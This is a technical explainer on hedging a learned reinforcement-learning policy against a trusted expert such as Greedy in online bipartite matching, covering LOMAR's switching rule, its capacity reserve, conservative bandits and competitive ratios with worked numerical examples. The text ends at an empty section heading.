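# Hedging a learned reinforcement-learning policy against an expert baseline: switching rules and proofs of reward lower bounds

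## The problem: good average reward, no floor

Hedging a learned policy against an expert lets a program use reinforcement learning in step-by-step decision problems without giving up a worst-case guarantee. The program runs the learned policy, which is trained and does well on average, alongside the expert, a hand-designed algorithm that people already trust. At each step, it takes the learned policy's action only if doing so guarantees that the total reward will stay above a set fraction of what the expert would have earned. Otherwise it takes a safer action.

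The technique is for online problems, in which requests arrive one at a time and each needs an irrevocable answer before the next one appears. A hotel that lets its last room at the low rate, for example, cannot take the room back when a guest who would pay the full rate arrives an hour later. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) defines an online algorithm as a rule that computes each answer from the requests so far, its own earlier answers and, if the algorithm is randomized, some coin tosses.

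### The matching problem

A standard problem of this kind is edge-weighted online bipartite matching. *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees* (Li, Yang and Ren, 2023) presents LOMAR, a hedging algorithm for this problem. The items on one side, such as advertisers or crowdsourcing workers, are fixed and known from the start, while the arrivals on the other, such as page views or tasks, appear one at a time. Each item has a capacity, the number of arrivals it can take. Each arrival has a reward for each item it could go to, and the algorithm either assigns it to one item with capacity left or skips it. Skipping earns nothing but uses no capacity, so it is worth considering when the rewards are low and capacity is short. The aim is to maximize the total reward over the whole instance, which is one complete sequence of arrivals and their rewards.

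| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | a fixed item |
| v | an arrival, numbered 1, 2, 3, … in order of appearance |
| w(u,v) | the reward for assigning arrival v to item u |
| w_min(u), w_max(u) | the smallest and largest reward that item u can bring |
| c(u) | the capacity of item u |
| R_v | the combined algorithm's total reward after arrival v |
| R^π_v | the total reward that the expert, π, would have after arrival v, had it made every decision from the start |

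The program computes the expert's total reward R^π in a virtual run, working out what the expert would have done with each arrival and adding up the rewards. This is possible because the next arrival does not depend on earlier assignments, a feature of the problem that Alomrani, Moravej and Khalil (2021) point out in *Deep Policies for Online Bipartite Matching*. For example, the same page views arrive regardless of which advertiser got the last one.

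Without free disposal, item u can take at most c(u) arrivals. With free disposal, it can take any number, but only the c(u) highest rewards count, so better assignments can later replace a poor early one. Free disposal suits display advertising, where advertisers welcome extra impressions, but not assigning work to people whose hours are already full. Li and colleagues treat both versions but focus on the harder one, without free disposal. Below, "matching" refers to that version unless free disposal is explicitly mentioned.

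### What training on averages leaves out

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, usually a neural network, that maps the current situation (the state) to an action. Training runs the policy on many instances and adjusts the network so that actions from high-scoring runs become more likely. Alomrani and colleagues applied this to matching. The state holds the arrivals and assignments so far, an action is an item or a skip, and the reward is w(u,v), so a run's score is the total reward of the finished matching. In a small example from their paper, with three items and three arrivals, the best matching is worth 22, taking the highest available reward each time yields 7, and the example policy gets 18. Over several synthetic and real datasets, their learned policies improved the matching by 3–10% on average, with no guarantee for any single instance.

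That last gap arises because training maximizes average reward over instances like those in the training data. A policy that earned nothing on one ordinary instance in a thousand would lose only about 0.1% of its average reward, which is easily hidden by the noise of training. The average also doesn't measure performance on instances unlike the training data. Li and colleagues list several causes of bad results: a shift between the training data and the inputs in use, imperfect generalization, a finite sample, and adversarially chosen inputs.

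They also measured one such shift. A policy trained on crowdsourcing instances with 10 workers and 60 tasks earned 5.8 on average on new instances of that size, while Greedy, the simple rule described below, earned 4.5. On instances with 100 workers and 100 tasks, the same policy earned 32.9 and Greedy earned 40.8. That is a drastic change of size, but the network accepts inputs of any size, so the software would not have prevented anyone from using the policy there.

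Unfamiliar inputs do not always do this much damage. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six reinforcement-learning algorithms to train policies that add and remove copies of a cloud service as traffic changes. They trained the policies on one traffic pattern and tested them on that pattern and five others. The policies from PPO, a widely used training algorithm, had no violations of the service targets on steady, periodic or gradually rising traffic, but averaged 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on a sudden spike. Zhang and colleagues read this as a failure to extrapolate, but PPO also averaged 12.6 violations on the pattern it had trained on, which weakens the evidence for that reading. A well-calibrated rule-based controller, which involves no training, had 30.0 violations on bursty traffic and 15.0 on the spike, and it cost less than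 PPO on all six patterns. Hedging between the two makes sense here because neither has fewer violations on every pattern.

More training or a stronger policy does not obviously provide a reward floor. Go programs play far above human level on average, yet *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three ways of defending them and found every defended program still vulnerable to the same family of attacks. One of the defenses repeatedly used an adversary to find new weaknesses and then trained the program against them.

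### The competitive ratio and Greedy

The usual benchmark for worst-case performance is OPT, the best total reward attainable with the whole instance known in advance. An algorithm's competitive ratio is the minimum, over all instances, of its reward (expected reward, if it is randomized) divided by OPT. An algorithm with ratio 1/2 earns at least half of OPT on every instance, including those designed by an adversary.

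Greedy, the usual expert for matching, assigns each arrival to whichever available item pays most. It never looks ahead, and it never skips an arrival while an item that would pay something has room. Li and colleagues, crediting a 2020 paper by Kim and Moon, give its ratio without free disposal as

1 / (1 + max w_max(u)/w_min(u)),

where the maximum runs over all items and every w_min(u) is above zero. A short accounting argument explains the formula. Write r for the largest value of w_max(u)/w_min(u), and consider any assignment in OPT's solution, of arrival v to item u.

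- Suppose u still had room under Greedy when v arrived. Then Greedy gave v to an item that paid at least w(u,v). All of OPT's assignments of this sort together earn no more than Greedy's total.
- Suppose u was already full. Then Greedy had collected at least w_min(u) for each unit of u's capacity, while OPT collects at most w_max(u) per unit. Assignments of this sort together earn at most r times Greedy's total.

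OPT is therefore at most 1 + r times Greedy's reward.

With rewards between 1 and 5, this gives a floor of one sixth, and Greedy can do that badly if some pairings are impossible. For example, suppose items A and B each have capacity 1. The first arrival is worth 1 at either item, and Greedy breaks the tie by putting it in A. The second arrival can go only to A, where it would be worth 5. Greedy ends with 1 and OPT with 6. One sixth is a weak guarantee, and the case for using Greedy as an expert rests more on how it performs in practice. Alomrani and colleagues cite experiments on unweighted matching by Borodin and others in which Greedy did about as well as more elaborate algorithms.

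The floor sinks towards zero as the range of rewards widens, and when rewards are unbounded, no algorithm has a positive ratio. *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* (Fahrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows why with two instances. Each has one item with capacity 1 and a first arrival worth 1. The second arrival is worth 0 in one instance and a very large amount W in the other, and the algorithm can't tell which instance it faces when it decides whether to assign the item to the first arrival. If it skips the first arrival and the second is worth 0, it earns 0 out of a possible 1. If it assigns the item to the first arrival and the second is worth W, it earns 1 out of a possible W.

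An algorithm that assigns the first arrival with probability 1/2 earns at least half of OPT in expectation on both instances, but longer sequences rule out a constant ratio even for randomized algorithms. Let the rewards be 1, W, W² and so on, and let the instance stop after any one of n arrivals. The latest arrival is worth far more than all the earlier ones together, so an algorithm with ratio q must give the item to each arrival with probability close to q or higher. Only one arrival can have the item, so the n probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore q is at most roughly 1/n, and n can be arbitrarily large.

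Positive ratios become possible again with some knowledge of the rewards. In *Algorithms for Online Matching, Assortment, and Pricing with Tight Weight-dependent Competitive Ratios*, Ma and Simchi-Levi (2019) assume a list of possible prices for each item. In their example, airline seats sell for 150 or 450. An algorithm with no limit on cheap sales may fill every plane at 150, so it cannot guarantee more than a third of OPT. Holding some seats back for the higher fare raises the guarantee, by their formula, to about 0.47. Free disposal also allows positive ratios. Greedy then achieves 1/2 whatever the rewards, and in *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55*, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) give a randomized algorithm that achieves 0.556.

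A guarantee relative to the expert needs none of these assumptions. If the expert has a competitive ratio against OPT, the guarantee also implies a proportional bound against OPT.

### Conservative bandits and untrusted predictions

The idea of a reward floor relative to a trusted default goes back to work on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) considers a company that wants to try new website content without its total revenue ever falling more than 10% below what the existing page would have earned. The algorithm tracks a budget, which is the reward so far minus 90% of what the default would have brought in. It tries a new option only if the budget would stay at zero or above even on a pessimistic estimate of the payoffs, and otherwise uses the default.

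The proof that such a rule guarantees its bound uses induction on an invariant, an inequality that holds after every step and implies the bound at the end. It shows that the inequality holds at the start, and that if it holds before a step, it also holds after that step. This covers sequences of any length. In the company's case, the invariant is that the budget is not negative. The budget starts at zero. Suppose it is not negative before some step. If the new option passes the test, the budget stays at zero or above, because that is what the test checks (as long as the payoff estimates are sound). If the option fails, the default runs and adds 10% of its payoff to the budget, so the budget again stays at zero or above.

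*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the constraint to reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. The part of the argument about the default policy no longer holds automatically there, because returning to that policy may not raise the budget at once. In matching, for example, the item the expert would choose may already be full.

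*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) began another line of work, on online algorithms that receive predictions of unknown quality. It introduced two measures that are still in use: consistency, the competitive ratio when the predictions are perfect, and robustness, the ratio when they are as bad as possible. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar, 2018) showed by example that naive use of predictions forfeits robustness. It then gave a remedy for ski rental, the problem of whether to rent skis by the day or buy them without knowing how many days of skiing lie ahead. The rule has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Its cost is at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the prediction is perfect, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum however wrong the prediction is. At λ = 1/2 those factors are 1.5 and 3, and a smaller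 λ lowers the first but raises the second. A recent method by Dallot and colleagues is simpler still. It follows the advice with a fixed probability and otherwise runs a standard algorithm, which guarantees a bound on the expected result rather than on each run.

LOMAR draws on both lines of work. Its learned policy serves as the untrusted prediction, and its floor is relative to a trusted policy, as in conservative bandits. The bandit test counts only rewards already earned. Li and colleagues point out that this is not enough when capacity can run out, so their switching rule also includes a reserve for what the expert could still gain.

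## Choosing what to promise

Before writing a switching rule, a designer has to decide what the rule should guarantee. Li and colleagues call a combined algorithm ρ-competitive against an expert π if, on every instance,

R ≥ ρR^π − B.

Here R is the algorithm's total reward, R^π is the expert's, and the slack B is a nonnegative constant that does not depend on the instance. With ρ = 0.8 and B = 0, the algorithm must earn at least 8 whenever the expert would have earned 10. LOMAR meets this guarantee for any expert and any ρ from 0 to 1. With B = 0, no algorithm can guarantee a ρ above 1 in general, because the expert's reward sometimes equals OPT.

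### Which expert

Suppose the expert always earns at least λ times OPT. Then, with B = 0,

R ≥ ρR^π ≥ ρλ · OPT,

so the combination is ρλ-competitive against OPT, under whatever assumptions the expert's own guarantee needs. For Greedy on rewards between 1 and 5, λ is one sixth, and ρ = 0.8 gives a floor of about 0.13 of OPT.

An expert's record on real instances deserves at least as much weight as its λ, because the expert with the highest λ is not necessarily the best choice. Online secretary matching (OSM) skips roughly the first 37% of arrivals. If arrivals come in random order, it earns at least 1/e (about 0.37) of OPT on average. Hedging against it at ρ = 0.8 lowers that guarantee to 0.29, which is still more than twice Greedy's figure. But when Li and colleagues tested both experts on movie recommendation, with 10 movies and 60 users per instance, OSM had the lower worst-case result.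 Greedy never fell below 0.723 of OPT on the 1,000 test instances, so hedging against it at ρ = 0.8 guaranteed about 0.58 of OPT on those instances, far more than either theorem provides.

Li and colleagues also suggest thinking of the expert as the solution already in use. The floor then means that the new system will earn at least, say, 80% of what the old one would have earned. Someone with several trusted algorithms can first combine them into a single expert.

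### What the slack buys

Consider one item with capacity 1. The first arrival is worth 3, and the expert takes it. The learned policy would skip it because it predicts an arrival worth 5. With B = 0 and any positive ρ, the combined algorithm can't allow the skip, since the instance might end there, leaving the expert with a reward of 3 and the algorithm with 0. At ρ = 0.8, it can allow the skip only if B is at least 2.4.

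This is why, as *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (2024) points out, LOMAR is guaranteed to match the reward of a perfect learned policy only at ρ = 0, where it has no floor. In the example, any algorithm that keeps the promise with B = 0 on every run has to take the 3, even if the 5 is coming, so the limitation is not specific to LOMAR's test.

The same slack removes a larger share of the floor on smaller instances, where the expert earns less. If the expert earns 100, a slack of 2.4 lowers the floor from 80 to 77.6. If the expert earns 11, which was Greedy's average in the movie experiments, the floor drops from 8.8 to 6.4. If the expert earns 3, the floor falls to zero. The slack also makes the bound against OPT ρλ · OPT − B, which is no longer proportional to OPT. Li and colleagues used B = 0 in their movie experiments.

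Setting ρ = 1 and using only B gives an additive promise, which is much stricter over a long sequence. Against an expert that earns 1 per step, ρ = 0.9 permits a loss of 100 after 1,000 steps and 10,000 after 100,000 steps, while B = 50 permits a loss of 50 at either point. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study a similar promise for a learner that repeatedly picks a combination of components, such as the links of a route, and sees only the losses of the ones it picked. Their algorithm's expected loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. This guarantee requires a baseline that uses every component at least some of the time. They prove that without such a baseline, protection this tight can leave the learner behind the best action by an amount of order T/log T, which is nearly as bad as not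 learning at all.

### At the end or after every step

ρ-competitiveness is a promise about the final total. But if the number of arrivals isn't known in advance, the promise has to hold after every arrival, because any of them could be the last.

When the length is known, a policy can meet a floor at the end without meeting it throughout. Suppose that the company with the 90% revenue floor plans for five years and that its existing page earns a steady income. It could experiment for the first six months, earn nothing, then use the existing page for the remaining four and a half years. That would meet the floor at the end, but the company might have run out of cash long before then. Wu and colleagues require the floor at all times for this reason. They also show that in bandits with random rewards, requiring the floor only at the end would not improve the best worst-case guarantee on learning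 performance.

One intermediate option is to promise a level of performance only at periodic checkpoints. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, consider a manager who checks performance every few days. They argue that a test at every step is often too strict in practice, since a learner can recover from a bad choice if it has time before the next checkpoint. In their analysis, the constraint adds less regret as the checkpoints become rarer.

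A stricter version sets a floor for each step. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), the expected reward in every round must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's reward in that round, and earlier gains can't offset a shortfall. In matching, such a rule would forbid skipping any arrival from which the expert earns something, so the learned policy could never save capacity for later. Some promises limit a running cost instead of protecting reward. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with a slack that grows by a fixed amount each round.

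### On every run or on average

A much simpler algorithm also gives a floor of ρR^π, but only in expectation. Before the first arrival, the program tosses a biased coin. With probability ρ it lets the expert handle the whole instance, and otherwise it lets the learned policy do so. If R^L is the learned policy's reward, the expected reward is

ρR^π + (1 − ρ)R^L,

which is at least ρR^π as long as rewards cannot be negative. There is no switching rule, no virtual run and no reserve. The program does have to toss the coin only once. If it tossed again at each arrival, the learned policy could fill items that the expert was going to need.

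Suppose the expert would earn 10 on some instance and the learned policy would earn nothing, perhaps because it keeps skipping arrivals to wait for better ones. With ρ = 0.8, the coin toss gives an expected reward of 8, but one run in five earns 0. LOMAR with B = 0 earns at least 8 on every run.

Li and colleagues report the average rewards of Greedy, of a learned policy on its own, and of the same policy under the switching rule. Comparing them helps show whether this certainty lowers the average reward. The coin-toss figures below follow from the first two averages.

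| ρ | Movies: coin toss | Movies: switching rule | Large crowdsourcing instances: coin toss | Large crowdsourcing instances: switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 36.1 | 33.6 |
| 0.6 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| 0.8 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 39.3 | 37.9 |

On the movie instances, where the learned policy beats Greedy, the switching rule has slightly higher average rewards than the coin toss and also guarantees a minimum reward on every instance. On the large crowdsourcing instances, where the learned policy does much worse than Greedy, the coin toss has the higher averages. This is probably because the switching rule lets a bad policy use up the permitted loss on instance after instance, while the coin toss runs Greedy alone on a share ρ of them. The advantage of switching is therefore its guarantee for each run, which does not ensure a better average.

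Choo, Jin and Shin (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching*, call this kind of strategy COINFLIP and treat it as the benchmark to improve on. They study matching in which the program can split an arrival between items and each item has one fixed reward per unit. At one setting, the formulas for their algorithm guarantee about 33% of OPT however bad the advice is, and 89% of what the advice would earn. A coin toss with the same 33% guarantee guarantees only 81% of the advice's reward. So, at least in this version of the problem, a coin toss is not the best available trade-off even for someone who cares only about expected reward.

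Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, note that variation between runs may be harmless for someone who faces many instances but undesirable for someone who faces only a few. They propose a measure between the average and the worst case, which is the mean result over a chosen fraction of runs, starting from the worst. In the example with rewards of 10 and 0, the coin toss averages 8 over all runs, 6 over the worst half and 0 over the worst fifth.

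They also find that randomizing sometimes has no benefit. In one-max search, a seller sees prices one at a time and must accept one of them, much like matching with a single item of capacity 1. If the seller cares about the average over the worst half of runs, or any smaller fraction, no randomized strategy has a better guarantee than the classic deterministic one.

When a program must learn the rewards from noisy data, the usual promise is that the floor holds with high probability. The designer picks an acceptable chance of failure, and a smaller chance requires more caution. Wu and colleagues prove both high-probability and in-expectation versions of their guarantee.

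### Four conditions for Markov decision processes

The usual model for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state, and chance can affect both. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* compares four ways to define a performance floor for these processes. In each, the learner must achieve at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's performance at every time t, so 1 − α corresponds to ρ.

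The first condition uses long-run gain, the average reward per step a policy would earn if it ran forever. After t steps, the gains of the policies the learner has used, counted once per step, must add up to at least (1 − α)t times the baseline's gain. But gain doesn't depend on the starting state or on the rewards earned before the policy settles down. For example, a delivery robot's policy might be to drive for 100 steps to a busy district, earning nothing, and then earn 1 per step from there on. This policy has a gain of 1, so a learner that has followed it for 100 steps easily meets the condition against a baseline with a gain of 0.9, even though it hasn't earned any reward.

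The second condition compares the rewards that the learner and the baseline actually receive:

r_1 + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α)(r_1^b + … + r_t^b),

where r_i is the learner's reward at step i and r_i^b is the baseline's. This is the most desirable promise, but no learner can be sure of keeping it, because even the optimal policy can have bad luck. Suppose each step pays 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the policy does, with separate draws for the learner and the baseline. After one step, there is a one in four chance that the baseline has 1 and the learner has 0. With α = 0.1, the chance of a shortfall is still more than one in five after 100 steps, although the two policies are equally good. To allow for luck, the condition would need a slack that grows in proportion to √t, and so it would get looser over time.

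*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) guarantees a floor on received reward with certainty, even with noisy rewards, in bandits where the default option gives a known constant reward. Its algorithm tries another option only if the floor would hold even if that option gave no reward. Suppose the default gives 0.5 per play and the floor is 90% of the default's total. Nine plays of the default then bring in 4.5, which is exactly the floor for ten plays, so the algorithm can try another option on the tenth. The method works because the baseline's total is certain and the default gives the same reward whatever came before. Neither condition generally holds in a Markov decision process.

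The third condition takes the expected value of both sides. The learner's side averages over everything that could have happened, including the different policies it would have chosen after different early results. This averages out luck and accounts for the states that the learner's choices lead to. But the learner goes through its learning process only once, so it has no data to estimate that average from. It could build a model of the environment and simulate its entire learning process there, but the computation would be prohibitive and the error would grow with t.

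The paper chooses the fourth condition, which is based on what the sequence of policies the learner has executed would earn on average. The learner can estimate this from the data it has. The estimate includes poor early rewards, which gain ignores, and it does not penalize bad luck, as received reward does. In problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, the condition simply compares the sum of the expected rewards of the policies used so far with the baseline's sum. Because chance influences which policies the learner picks, the condition can only hold with high probability, and the paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, meets it in that sense. This promise is weaker than it may sound to a company that needs the income, because a learner can satisfy the condition and still, through bad luck, earn less than 90% of what the baseline would have earned.

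### Why LOMAR can promise received reward

LOMAR's guarantee has the same form as the second condition. It is attainable in matching because the combined algorithm and the expert's virtual run receive the same inputs. The program has each arrival's possible payment for every item before it must choose, so it can compute exactly what the expert's choice would earn. Neither choice affects which arrivals come later, and a day of poor arrivals reduces both totals. This is like giving both policies the same draws in the example with random payments of 1 and 0, so that neither could fall behind through luck.

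Exact virtual runs are also possible in some problems where actions do change the state. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) choose between several controllers for a physical system with unknown disturbances. They assume that the disturbances do not depend on the program's choices and that the program can work out each disturbance's effect from what it observes. If a model predicts that a room will reach 20.0 degrees and it actually reaches 20.7, the disturbance added 0.7. Adding 0.7 to the prediction for another controller gives the temperature that controller would have produced. Nakamura and colleagues use these replays to keep expected cost close to that of the best controller, but they don't guarantee a minimum performance on each run. Their program learns the disturbance and the cost only after it has acted, whereas in matching the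 program knows the current rewards in time to test the current action.

A replay is impossible when the outcome of one action reveals nothing about the others. If a visitor ignores one advertisement, the website doesn't find out whether they would have clicked on a different one. The rewards in LOMAR's guarantee must therefore be known on arrival, and they can differ from the amounts eventually received. In the crowdsourcing experiments, w(u,v) is the payment for the task multiplied by the worker's probability of completing it successfully. The floor applies to the expected value of the assignments, calculated from those probabilities. The money actually earned can still fall below the floor if too many workers fail or the probabilities are wrong.

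## Writing the switching rule

A switching rule has to maintain its guarantee while the instance is still in progress. A program that has all its inputs in advance can run two methods and keep the better answer, but an online program can't, as Li, Yang and Ren (2023) point out in *Robustified Learning for Online Optimization with Memory Costs*. They also reject penalizing violations of the guarantee during training, because the trained policy could still violate it when it meets a bad instance in use. LOMAR therefore tests every proposal from the learned policy just before acting on it.

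### What LOMAR does at each arrival

LOMAR keeps two sets of records. The real records hold the assignments it has made, the capacity left and the reward so far. The virtual records hold the same information for the expert's virtual run. When arrival v appears with its rewards, the algorithm by Li and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. Advance the virtual run. The expert chooses an item or a skip using the virtual records, and the program updates them. This gives R^π_v.
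2. Score the items. For each item u, the neural network computes a threshold from w(u,v) and the item's history, such as the average reward of its assignments so far. The item's score is w(u,v) minus the threshold.
3. Pick a proposal. This is the option with the highest score among the items with real capacity left and a skip, which always scores 0.
4. Test the proposal. If it passes, take it.
5. If it fails, take the expert's choice from step 1, provided that the item still has real capacity.
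6. If the expert's item is full, skip the arrival.
7. Update the real records. This gives R_v.

The thresholds let the policy save an item for a later arrival with a higher reward. Suppose an arrival's reward is 3 at item a and 4 at item b, and the network's thresholds are 1 and 3.5. Subtracting the thresholds gives scores of 2 and 0.5, so the policy proposes a, although b has the higher reward. That makes sense if better arrivals for b usually come later.

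The expert must work from the virtual records in step 1. If it used the real ones, any capacity the learned policy had wasted would also lower the expert's total, and the floor would drop along with the reward it is supposed to protect.

### Why comparing totals is not enough

The switching rule fails if step 4 takes the proposal whenever the promised bound, R_v ≥ ρR^π_v − B, would hold afterwards. Two arrivals are enough to show this.

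Let items a, b and c each have capacity 1 and a maximum reward of 5. The expert is Greedy, ρ is 0.5 and B is 0.

| Arrival | Reward at a | Reward at b | Reward at c | Greedy's choice | Greedy's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | b | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | a | 9 |

At arrival 1, the learned policy proposes a. Accepting it would bring the combined algorithm's total to 3, which is above the floor of 2 (half of Greedy's total), so the proposal passes. At arrival 2, Greedy's total rises to 9, which raises the floor to 4.5. The combined algorithm has already used a, so it can earn at most 1, from c, for a total of 4. This is below the floor, so the guarantee fails if the instance ends here.

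The comparison at arrival 1 did not account for Greedy still having item a when the combined algorithm did not. The resulting loss is limited only by the size of the rewards. If the reward for arrival 2 at a were 500 instead of 5, the combined algorithm would end with at most 4, compared with 504 for Greedy.

Larger capacities don't help. Suppose each item has a capacity of 30, and 30 copies of arrival 1 are followed by 30 copies of arrival 2. If the learned policy puts the whole first batch in a, it earns 90 while Greedy earns 120 from b. In the second batch, Greedy earns 5 per arrival and the combined algorithm at most 1. The obvious test can still pass for the first 20 of these arrivals. From the 21st on, every action fails it, but a has been full since the end of the first batch. Greedy finishes with 270, so the floor is 135, and the combined algorithm has at most 120. Doubling the capacities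 and the number of arrivals would double the shortfall.

The same test works for conservative bandits because their default option never runs out, but here the item that Greedy chooses at arrival 2 is already full.

Like capacity limits, a cost for changing the action from one step to the next can cause this failure. Li and colleagues describe it in problems such as energy scheduling. Suppose a program must keep its total cost within 1.5 times the expert's, and each unit of change costs 1. The expert's total so far is 4, the program's is 6, and their current actions are 3 units apart. If the expert repeats its action at a cost of 1, the program's limit rises to 7.5. Copying the expert would add 3 for the change and 1 for the step, bringing the program's total to 10. Repeating its own previous action may cost even more.

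### Deriving the reserve

A better test must also include what the expert could still gain from the difference in capacity. To find that amount, suppose that after the current arrival the program went back to copying the expert's choices wherever possible.

Arrivals for which the combined algorithm can copy the expert's choice do no harm, because for a reward of w the algorithm gains w while the floor rises by only ρw. The danger comes from arrivals that the expert assigns to an item already full in the real records, because the combined algorithm then gains nothing and the floor still rises by ρw.

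The number of such arrivals has a simple limit. Let k(u) be the number of units of item u that the combined algorithm will have used if it accepts the proposal, and let k^π(u) be the number the expert has used in the virtual run. Both include the current arrival. The expert can assign at most c(u) − k^π(u) more arrivals to u, and the combined algorithm has room for c(u) − k(u) of them. The number it can't copy is therefore at most

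[c(u) − k^π(u)] − [c(u) − k(u)] = k(u) − k^π(u),

or zero if this is negative. The capacity cancels out, leaving just the extra units that the combined algorithm has used. Each blocked arrival pays at most w_max(u), so the reserve is

G = Σ_u max(0, k(u) − k^π(u)) · w_max(u).

The full test accepts a proposal x for arrival v if

R_{v−1} + w(x,v) ≥ ρ(R^π_v + G) − B,

where w(x,v) is 0 if x is a skip. An induction over the arrivals turns this reasoning into a proof. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay*, build a reserve for a different problem on the same idea, treating the expert's future actions as a backup plan and setting aside enough to cover the cost of using it.

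In their two-page summary of LOMAR, Li and colleagues omit the plus sign between R^π_v and the sum in the formula for the test. Read literally, the formula multiplies the two. The right-hand side would be −B whenever the reserve was zero, and a policy that skipped every arrival would pass every time.

In the example, accepting the proposal at arrival 1 would give these counts:

| Item | Units used by the combined algorithm | Units used by Greedy | Extra units | Reserve |
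|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is therefore

3 ≥ 0.5 × (4 + 5) − B = 4.5 − B.

With B = 0, the proposal fails, so LOMAR follows Greedy and puts arrival 1 in b, which earns 4 and leaves a free for arrival 2. With B = 2, the right-hand side is 2.5 and the proposal passes. LOMAR may then have to skip arrival 2, but the 3 it has already earned is above the floor at that point, 0.5 × 9 − 2 = 2.5. Any slack of at least 1.5 would let the proposal pass. Without slack, ρ would have to be at most one third for it to pass.

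The order of the steps matters. If the program tested the proposal before advancing the virtual run, Greedy's total would still be 0, the right-hand side would be 0.5 × (0 + 5) = 2.5, and the proposal would pass even with B = 0.

Item b needs no reserve because the combined algorithm has used less of it than Greedy, so it has room for anything Greedy could still assign to b. But the spare unit of b can't make up for the missing unit of a, since the next arrival might yield a reward only if assigned to a. The formula therefore replaces negative differences with zero before adding them up. Otherwise the −1 at b would cancel the +1 at a, and the formula would reduce to the obvious test.

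### How much freedom the test leaves

Moving the terms around gives

R_v − ρR^π_v + B ≥ ρG.

The left side is the budget from conservative bandits plus the slack. The right side is the part of that budget the program must hold back. As long as LOMAR has made the same choices as the expert, its budget is (1 − ρ)R^π + B, which grows with each reward, so a proposal that fails early in an instance can pass later.

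Suppose another arrival, worth 3 at c and nothing elsewhere, comes before the two in the example. Greedy and LOMAR both take it. When the learned policy then proposes a for the arrival worth 3 at a and 4 at b, the test is 6 ≥ 0.5 × (7 + 5), which holds with equality even when B = 0. The next arrival is worth 5 at a and brings Greedy's total to 12. LOMAR has already used a, so its total stays at 6, exactly half of Greedy's.

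The effect also appears when the capacities are 30. If the policy proposes a for all 30 copies of arrival 1, the obvious test accepts every proposal. The full test rejects the first, accepts the second and rejects the third. Over the whole batch, it sends 17 arrivals to a and 13 to b. LOMAR then has a reward of 103 and 13 units of a left. If it copies Greedy in the second batch until a is full, its reward reaches 168, well above the floor of 135.

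With no slack, the policy has very little freedom at the start. On the first arrival of an instance, with ρ = 0.5 and Greedy as the expert, a proposal for a different item passes only if its reward is at least the average of Greedy's reward and that item's maximum. The proposal's reward can't be higher than either, so it must equal both. The policy can therefore depart from Greedy only when two items tie and the one it prefers gives its maximum reward. For any higher ρ, it can't do even that. A skip also fails if Greedy earns any reward.

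The two extreme values of ρ are useful for checking code. At ρ = 0, every proposal passes because rewards are never negative. At ρ = 1 and B = 0, LOMAR nearly always copies the expert. If their records are identical so far, LOMAR can assign an arrival differently only if the expert gets no reward from it and the policy's item gives its maximum reward.

A program could also build up its budget in advance by following the expert for a fixed period and then switching to the learner. Wu and colleagues analyze this strategy for bandits and call it BudgetFirst. The opening period must be long enough to cover the worst loss the learner might later make. This multiplies the bound on regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best option, by a factor of order 1/(αμ_0), where α is the fraction of the default's reward that the learner may give up and μ_0 is the default's mean payoff. For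 α = 0.1 and μ_0 = 0.5, 1/(αμ_0) is 20. Their main algorithm instead tests in every round, which only adds a term to the bound. In matching, a fixed opening period would also let the expert use up capacity that the learned policy might have saved.

### When the maximum reward is unknown

The reserve depends on w_max(u), which the designer may not know exactly. Overestimating it makes the test stricter than necessary, and underestimating it can violate the guarantee. In the example with the extra arrival at c, the proposal passed the test on the assumption that a would never yield more than 5. If a then yielded 7, Greedy would reach 14 and the floor would be 7, but LOMAR would still have 6.

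If there is no reliable upper limit, the designer can set w_max(u) to infinity. Using even one more unit of an item than the expert then makes the reserve infinite, which no finite slack can offset. A proposal passes only if LOMAR would have used no more of any item than the expert and the totals satisfy R_v ≥ ρR^π_v − B. LOMAR therefore never uses more of an item than the expert has used at the same point.

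The learned policy can still save capacity for later. At arrival 1 in the example, it can't take a, however large B is. But with B = 2 it can skip the arrival, since 0 ≥ 0.5 × 4 − 2. That keeps b free for a later arrival worth 5, which Greedy would have no room for.

Code for this case should check the counts directly. In standard floating-point arithmetic, infinity times zero is NaN (not a number), and comparisons with NaN are false, so a program that put infinity into the formula would reject every proposal.

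### Where the test is stricter than necessary

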